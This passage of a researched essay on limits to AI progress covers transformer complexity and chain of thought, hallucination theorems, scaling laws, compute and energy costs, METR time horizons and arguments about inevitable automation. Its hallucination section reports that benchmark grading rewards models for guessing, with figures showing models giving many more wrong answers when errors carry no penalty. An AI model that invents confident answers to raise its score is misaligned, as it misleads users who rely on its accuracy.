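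Cup A ends up second. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up fifth, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to find its position. Adding numbers is easier for a shallow circuit because their order doesn't matter.

Helpers working in parallel could follow the cups faster than one person. One helper combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while another combines the third and fourth, and so on. In the next round, they combine those results in pairs. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the depth of TC0 circuits cannot grow.

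Nobody has proved that a constant number of rounds is too few to track the five cups. The reason to suspect it is Barrington's 1986 theorem about NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. He showed that a very shallow circuit can turn any problem in NC1 into one about rearranging five objects, such as the cups. So if TC0 circuits could track the cups, they could solve everything in NC1, which most complexity theorists doubt.

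The claim that a one-pass transformer can't track swaps therefore rests on a theorem and an unproved conjecture. It also applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged, so a large model might handle short series correctly. They nevertheless suspected a weakness in building ever larger models. Training at that scale depends on parallel computation, and they speculated that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

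### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal also identified the exception to their theorem, which treats the model as giving a single answer. They noted that letting it use its own previous output "would violate our formal setup". Language models normally work this way, reading their own text before choosing each new token. A model that writes down the row after each swap can apply the next swap to the latest row, so it never has to follow the whole series at once. Every new token gets its own pass through all the layers, so the total depth of the calculation grows with the length of the text.

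Researchers call these written intermediate steps a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from a given number of these steps.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
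| Proportional to n | Every task that needs only a fixed number of internal states, and some others |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so tracking them takes 120 states and a number of written steps proportional to the number of swaps. The proof for P uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The model writes one token per machine step and looks back through its own text to find what the machine had stored. Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

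These gains require some idealized features, including a simplified form of attention, the operation that collects information from other positions. Even then, a model that writes polynomially many steps can solve only problems in P, so if P ≠ NP, it can't solve every case of an NP-complete problem.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of written steps by training small transformers to find the combined result of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy stayed at about 20% in most settings, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did the task well.

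The written steps might have helped only by giving those models more information during training. Li and colleagues tested this by training other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without letting them read those arrangements while working out the answer. These models didn't learn the task well, which suggests that being able to reuse the written steps made the difference. In another task, the model had to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime below 1,000. A single layer was enough when the model wrote out its steps.

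Experiments on larger models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with six billion adjustable numbers solved 20.6% of grade-school mathematics problems with written steps and only 5.2% without them. In the paper's own tests on three models, written steps helped with mathematics but made almost no difference on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice exams that it classes as TC0 tasks. That label is loose, because a complexity class describes how difficulty grows with the length of the input, and a fixed exam has no such growth. The models may also have had little room to improve on those exams.

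Developers now train many models to reason in writing before they answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. V3 had difficulty partly because it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters, but writing out the steps overcame that problem.

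### What models learn in practice

A theorem that transformers can compute something shows only that suitable parameter values exist, and training may never find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied what a model can learn from short examples and then apply reliably to much longer ones. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking each token's position, the TC0 limit again applies to what a model can learn this way, even if it writes out its steps. The proof relies on an idealized account of learning, but small transformers trained to track rearrangements did fail on longer inputs.

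The main difficulty is finding the right place in a long text. Kraus and colleagues avoided it by giving each storage location its own label, called a signpost, and by recording each change instead of just the new value. The model can then work out what a location holds by counting the changes. The number of labels has to grow with the problem, so this solution drops the assumption of a fixed vocabulary. In their experiments, signposts and recorded changes helped small models handle longer inputs, and the same ideas led to better prompts for existing language models.

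A problem can also be inside TC0 and still be hard for a transformer. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) gave 17 tasks to five large language models, with reasoning switched off because the theories they were testing concern a single pass. Fifteen of the tasks are in TC0, but at the largest input size only two of those 15 were solved by any model. None of the models solved the other two tasks, which involve finding whether a route connects two points in a network and probably lie outside TC0.

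These failures don't confirm the theory's explanation, however. Small transformers also failed to learn whether a string has an even number of 1s, and couldn't even fit their training examples. Threshold circuits can solve that problem, so Altabaa and colleagues blamed training. A model that fails at a task may have reached a mathematical limit, or its developers may not have found a good way to train it.

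### Why pretrained models make things up

The other theorem concerns hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, studied models that had been through only this stage and proved that it leads to errors even when the training text contains none.

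They did this by turning the model into a judge of true and false statements. Suppose half of a collection consists of valid statements from the source of the training text and half of random, plausible errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

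error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match reality. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that the judge would accept and the share of the training text that the judge would accept. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when the gap is large, the model can improve its predictions by raising or lowering the probability of all the accepted statements together.

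A model with no data on anyone's birthday might spread its guesses evenly over 365 days. For each person, 364 dates are wrong and two answers are valid: the right date and "I don't know". The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right ones. The judge therefore misclassifies half of the collection, and δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

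For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem suggests that a base model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This rule of thumb builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen only once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

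The exact guarantee is a little weaker. With N training examples and a share s of facts that appear once, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For 100 million examples, s = 20% and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum of 18%. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, so the formula gives no useful minimum for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

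Calibration is the condition that developers can drop. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of ordinary text. A company that sells an assistant doesn't need it to reproduce the statistics of the internet. After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful, and they can train it to reply "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

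### Tests that reward guessing

Finished models still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might earn the point and can't lose any, so a model gets the highest expected score by guessing whenever it is unsure. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for an answer rated fair despite invented facts.

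They proposed penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. A model that is right with probability p scores an average of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points by answering, which is positive only when p is above 75%. At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.2 points, and at 70% it loses 0.2. A penalty of 1 moves the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 moves it to 90%.

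Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the paper. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. One version didn't mention the scoring, and the other included instructions explaining that errors carried no penalty.

| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
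|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | No penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the questions didn't mention scoring, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, those same answers would average −0.46 points per question for GPT-5-mini and −2.10 for o4-mini, so the ranking would reverse. When GPT-5-mini was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it gave over three and a half times as many of them, and its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points.

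Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and gave no answer if the two responses disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but lowered their accuracy on the ordinary test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, so a company competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use the method. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose.

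Stating the penalty didn't solve the problem. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero unless they used the double-checking method, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiments also don't show how much hallucination would fall if companies trained their models for years under the new scoring. In everyday use, people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. Still, the results are strong evidence that grading affects how often models invent answers. The people who run the tests can change the grading without any new discovery, though a company that adopts the new scoring alone may fall behind on the rankings everyone else still uses.

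### A test for claimed limits

Both theorems can seem to set permanent limits on AI, and Kalai and colleagues list several articles arguing that hallucination is inevitable. A useful test of any such claim is whether people can drop one of its assumptions and still get what they want.

Sometimes the assumption is hidden in a definition. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier theory of hallucination by Kalai and Vempala, which treats a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a model trained on older mathematics would also be a hallucination, though nobody would want to prevent it. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because it holds for any choice of which statements count as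 errors.

Other assumptions are much harder to drop. Kalai and colleagues note that even a superhuman AI couldn't decrypt a message if no efficient algorithm can. Likewise, if no document or person can supply someone's birthday, no training method will reveal it. But a model can decline to guess in both cases, so neither limit forces it to hallucinate.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the mathematical limit on a single pass, but the amount of computation required is still a practical limit. A model that tracks a thousand swaps by writing a thousand rows must finish each row before starting the next, so it loses much of the benefit of parallel computation. For some tasks, the number of steps has to grow with the size of the problem. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a single-layer model that must look up one item, use the result to look up another, and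 so on. The minimum number of written steps it needs grows with the square root of the number of items, so a table 100 times as large raises the minimum tenfold. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise warned that taking all the steps their result for P allows would probably be impractical for a large model.

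## Whether rising costs and scarce inputs will stop AI progress

AI progress could fizzle without reaching any mathematical limit if each improvement cost so much more than the last that nobody would pay for the next. Aaronson and Barak considered this possibility, imagining data and computation requirements that rise steeply with performance. By 2023, researchers had measured how steeply these requirements rose for language models built with the methods of the time.

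### The 2022 formula

The measurements use pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-seven chance would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

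At Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

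Most developers had been training models with too many parameters on too little data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over seven points more than Gopher.

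The formula's second term is 0.083 for Chinchilla, and its third is 0.163. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take a hundred times the compute and reduce the two terms to 0.038 and 0.086, for a loss of 1.81. Each further hundredfold increase in compute would roughly halve the remaining loss above 1.69.

The constants in the formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the errors worse. Their own fit is

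loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

For the model with 700 billion parameters, the 2022 formula predicts a loss slightly below the minimum in the 2024 formula.

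The advice to increase parameters and text together held up better. The 2024 formula gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 115 points in another of DeepMind's charts.

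The formula is less reliable as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its errors grew with the gap in compute between the models used to fit it and the models it was predicting. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) adds that the formula often fits worse than alternatives and lacks theoretical support. The formula summarizes experiments with 2022 training methods, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged developers to find methods with better exponents.

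### What the lowest possible loss means

No amount of compute takes the loss below the constant 1.69, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. This limit on loss is not necessarily a limit on intelligence, because predictors of very different ability can reach the same minimum loss. When predicting fair die rolls, for example, a brilliant mathematician can do no better than a child who knows the dice are fair. The best either can do is give each number a one-in-six chance, for a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79.

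Ordinary text contains many such tokens, like a stranger's birthday or the name a novelist picks for a character. The minimum therefore depends on the text. When *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results from a different collection of web pages, the constant was about 1.87.

Large gains in ability can also leave the average loss almost unchanged. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard mathematical problem, and the probability a model gives each of those answers rises from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1. The model's average loss falls by only ln(1,000)/10,000, or about 0.0007, but its users would notice a big improvement.

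Finally, after pretraining, models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. The aim of this stage is a correct solution, which may be something no human would have written.

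### Text, electricity, chips and money

The floor therefore doesn't limit what AI can do, but developers still need more inputs for every step towards it.

Text is the input closest to running out. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a model with a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Their figures imply that DeepMind's whole text collection held only about 2.4 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, so companies often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

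Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Vladimir Nesov guessed in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter, which would be about 27 trillion tokens in total.

Higher prices can't quickly produce more human writing, so the supply of public text is limited to what people have already written. More text exists in private messages, medical records and copyrighted books, but using it depends on permission. Developers can also get more from the text they have. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text, though further repetition soon adds little. Reinforcement learning needs far less human writing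 because the model produces its own attempts, but it works best where a computer can check the answers.

An example makes the other three inputs easier to compare. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a well-run training job. Suppose that training lasts 100 days and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and costs $2 an hour to rent.

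| Operations | H100 chips | Power | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^28 | 2.9 million | 4 gigawatts | $14 billion |
| 10^30 | 290 million | 400 gigawatts | $1.4 trillion |

Newer chips would reduce every figure in the table, but each figure would still be a hundred times the one above it.

The price of electricity is a minor obstacle. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for the first run costs about $8 million, or 6% of the chip rental. Getting enough power to the chips is harder. The second run needs four gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. Nothing in physics prevents a company from using that much, and it can divide the work among several sites or build its own generators. But it needs planning approval, transmission lines and a utility willing to connect it, and local opposition can stop such projects, as it stopped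 many nuclear plants. Permission and construction time therefore limit the second run. The third run would take most of the electricity the United States generates, and a company could not get that much soon even with every permit.

The main limits on chips are factories and price. A chip takes about three months to make, as geohot noted, but a new factory takes years to build. Memory is a separate constraint, because the chips must be able to read a model's parameters very quickly. At one byte per parameter, the parameters of a ten-trillion-parameter model alone would fill the memory of 125 H100s. Models with several trillion parameters became practical to offer widely only in late 2025, when companies began installing systems with enough fast memory. Access to advanced chips also depends on permission, because the US government restricts their export.

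Chips could become much more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. The H100 in the example above uses about a billion times as much energy for each operation. Each operation involves many bits, so the possible improvement is less than a billionfold, but it is still large.

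The returns investors expect limit how much AI companies can spend. Investors have been generous so far. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions Anthropic's recent "blockbuster IPO", its first sale of shares to the public. A few companies could pay $14 billion for a training run if they expected it to earn more. A $1.4 trillion run would equal about a fifth of annual US federal spending. If scale were the only way to improve a model, progress would slow sharply somewhere between the table's second and third rows.

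### How discoveries have moved the limits

AI progress hasn't come only from scale. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, the amount in the table's first row, even counting reinforcement learning. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

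Under the 2022 formula, raising compute from Chinchilla's level to 10^26 operations would lower the loss only from 1.94 to 1.80. Chinchilla scored 32% on MMLU's college mathematics questions, where random guessing earns 25%. Four years later, Anthropic's models were proving famous conjectures. The comparison is imperfect because, as Nesov noted, Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. All these models can also use far more compute on an answer than Chinchilla did. Anthropic hasn't published which new algorithms it used or how much each one helped, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

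An outside estimate supports Kaplan's general point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods would cut the compute needed for a given result about a hundredfold in two and a half years. A result that would take $14 billion of chip rental with today's methods would then cost about $140 million.

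The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

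The cost of a given level of AI performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that no competitor has. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that part of the fall may be a subsidy, because investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. A subsidy could explain some of the fall, but hardly the 725-fold drop in the science example.

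Another reader, Mira, raised a problem that matters more for AI-Fizzle. A company that hands real work to an AI also pays for failed attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result. Mira expected that total to fall much more slowly than the price of a test answer. The original argument for a fizzle was that humans might remain cheaper than AI in most jobs, and a low price per answer doesn't refute that if someone still has to check every answer.

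The cost of answering old questions could keep falling even if progress at the frontier stalled, so the difficulty of the work that models can do also matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon for software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then managed about five hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

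METR's update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and had become harder to measure. But progress was uneven. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

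Time horizons also make early AI progress look more impressive than it was. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This distortion gives no reason to discount the recent gains on tasks lasting many hours.

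### Why progress could still slow

Much of the recent speed of AI progress came from reinforcement learning, which may not provide the same boost again. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability when companies introduced reasoning models. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code but no outside tools.

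The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated in early 2026 that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can easily multiply a small part of its budget by ten, but once that part is large, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

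AI might make up for this by helping to invent the next methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this had already happened. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But outsiders can't fully check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

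The doubling may have another explanation. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when AI systems were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic did so later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, Anthropic now improves faster than it used to, but there is no reason to expect its speed to keep doubling.

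Research also needs compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, modeled software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplied research labor by ten while the compute for experiments stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli estimated under half, because the company had also expanded its compute for experiments. On this account, a chip shortage would slow the search for methods that need fewer chips.

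### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

The same worry arises in a more technical form in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving AI software while the amount of hardware stays about the same. Many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Using a mixture of experts might save only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations, but 75% in a run of 10^25.

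Forecasters often estimate whether an explosion in AI progress is possible from r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvements makes the next come sooner. If r is below 1, diminishing returns cause progress to fade. Suppose researchers discover mixtures of experts when training runs are small, but measure the benefit only once runs are much larger. They would credit the discovery with a fourfold gain that partly came from the extra hardware. The gain would have been smaller with fixed hardware, so the historical value of r is too high.

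This objection also weakens the evidence against the view that AI progress will fizzle. If the supply of power or chips stopped growing, the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency might shrink too, so developers couldn't rely on better methods to make up for the missing hardware.

Davidson accepts the objection but expects its effect to be small, because companies probably compare new models with ones they trained only months earlier. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. A fair comparison would use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the new methods are actually 2.5 times as efficient.

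This correction matters more the closer r is to 1. A drop from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter, and r falls by the same proportion. An estimate of 2 would fall to 1.5, which still points to an explosion, while an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which points to a fade.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them. It is sometimes unclear even whether a particular method's advantage grows or shrinks as models get larger. Hoffmann and colleagues cited a 2022 study in which the advantage of mixtures of experts shrank as models grew, the opposite of Davidson's example. But they warned that the study might have underestimated the advantage because it trained every model on the same amount of text.

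### What would show a fizzle

A flattening line on a chart of test scores would be weak evidence that AI is "hitting the wall." In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference anywhere on the scale. A test's scores level off near 100% even if models keep improving, and a different choice of questions can turn a curve into a straight line.

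Compute and money have natural units, so measures based on them would give clearer signs. One is the compute needed to match the best model from a year earlier. If that stopped falling for several years, even though companies still had researchers and chips to look for better methods, new discoveries would no longer be moving the limits. Another is the full cost of a finished job, including failed attempts and human checking. If that settled above what people charge for the same work in most occupations, the economic version of AI-Fizzle would have happened, however well AI did at mathematics.

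Pretraining loss can give an early warning that AI progress is stalling. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, partly because OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to set voluntary limits, and both curves are still falling. A flat curve wouldn't be enough to show that progress had stalled, since reinforcement learning could keep improving the models.

The evidence that best fits a fizzle so far is AI's weakness at tasks requiring judgement. That evidence would be much stronger if METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed tests useful several model generations from now. Observers would also have to rule out a political cause. If governments refused grid connections or banned large training runs, progress might stop even though researchers could still have found cheaper and better methods.

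## The argument that economic incentives fix the path

Governments could probably stop AI progress by banning large training runs, but they would also have to keep refusing the benefits of AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that no government could refuse for long. They think AI that does entire jobs without human help will arrive whatever anyone decides now, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for someone else to build it.

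Barnett and colleagues write that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have already fixed the course of civilization, at least to a first approximation. This claim, which doesn't rest on a theorem, is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it.

All three founded Mechanize, which is trying to automate the whole economy, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They gain if talented people believe resistance is pointless. That is a good reason to check their argument closely, though it doesn't make it wrong.

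### From the telescope to full automation

Technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it. Engineers call this network of dependencies the tech tree, a term from strategy games. Barnett and colleagues stress that nobody designed the network.

Proponents of this argument also point out that inventors often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum, by passing a current through aluminum oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone,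 with almost identical designs. The sociologist Robert K. Merton considered such multiple discoveries "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one".

AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

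These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never lived, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But the cases are weaker evidence about whole societies. Hall and Héroult knew much the same chemistry, had electric generators and could sell aluminum to industrial economies, so their example doesn't show what would have happened if a government had changed those circumstances. A list of inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented but didn't.

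Civilizations that developed separately provide a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities built on rectangular grids, a concept of zero, money, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this to eyes, which evolved independently in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus but have much the same parts in both. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

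The resemblance is real, but it depends on which features one lists. The Spanish also had steel weapons and ocean-going ships, and they conquered the Aztec capital within two years. Two societies can be broadly similar and still differ in the ways that decide what happens to them.

Barnett and colleagues then have to explain why people have managed to stop some technologies. They argue that a society can easily give up a technology that has a good substitute, such as nuclear power, or one whose benefits would take many decades to appear, such as human cloning. But nuclear weapons offered an immediate advantage that nothing else could match, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

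They put AI in the same group as nuclear weapons because it promises to raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. They expect AI to assist workers at first, but they think systems that need a human will lose out in the long run. A person with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm can clean only one room at a time, while a company with a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, unattended.

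### How competition selects technologies

Many people would rather not see their jobs automated, so this argument needs a mechanism that would lead to automation anyway. Allan Dafoe, then an academic, described one in 2015 and called it military–economic adaptationism. In his account, when one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, its rivals must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. By February 2025 Dafoe was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and he explained the idea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Responding to historians' common claim that technology only opens a door and doesn't force people to do anything, he said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

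Competition can produce a result that nobody likes, because it favors whatever helps a group win, even if that may not improve its members' lives. Dafoe's example is farming, which spread across most of the world even though the typical person's health and welfare probably declined for thousands of years. Foragers who preferred their old life could keep it only until a larger population of farmers wanted their land.

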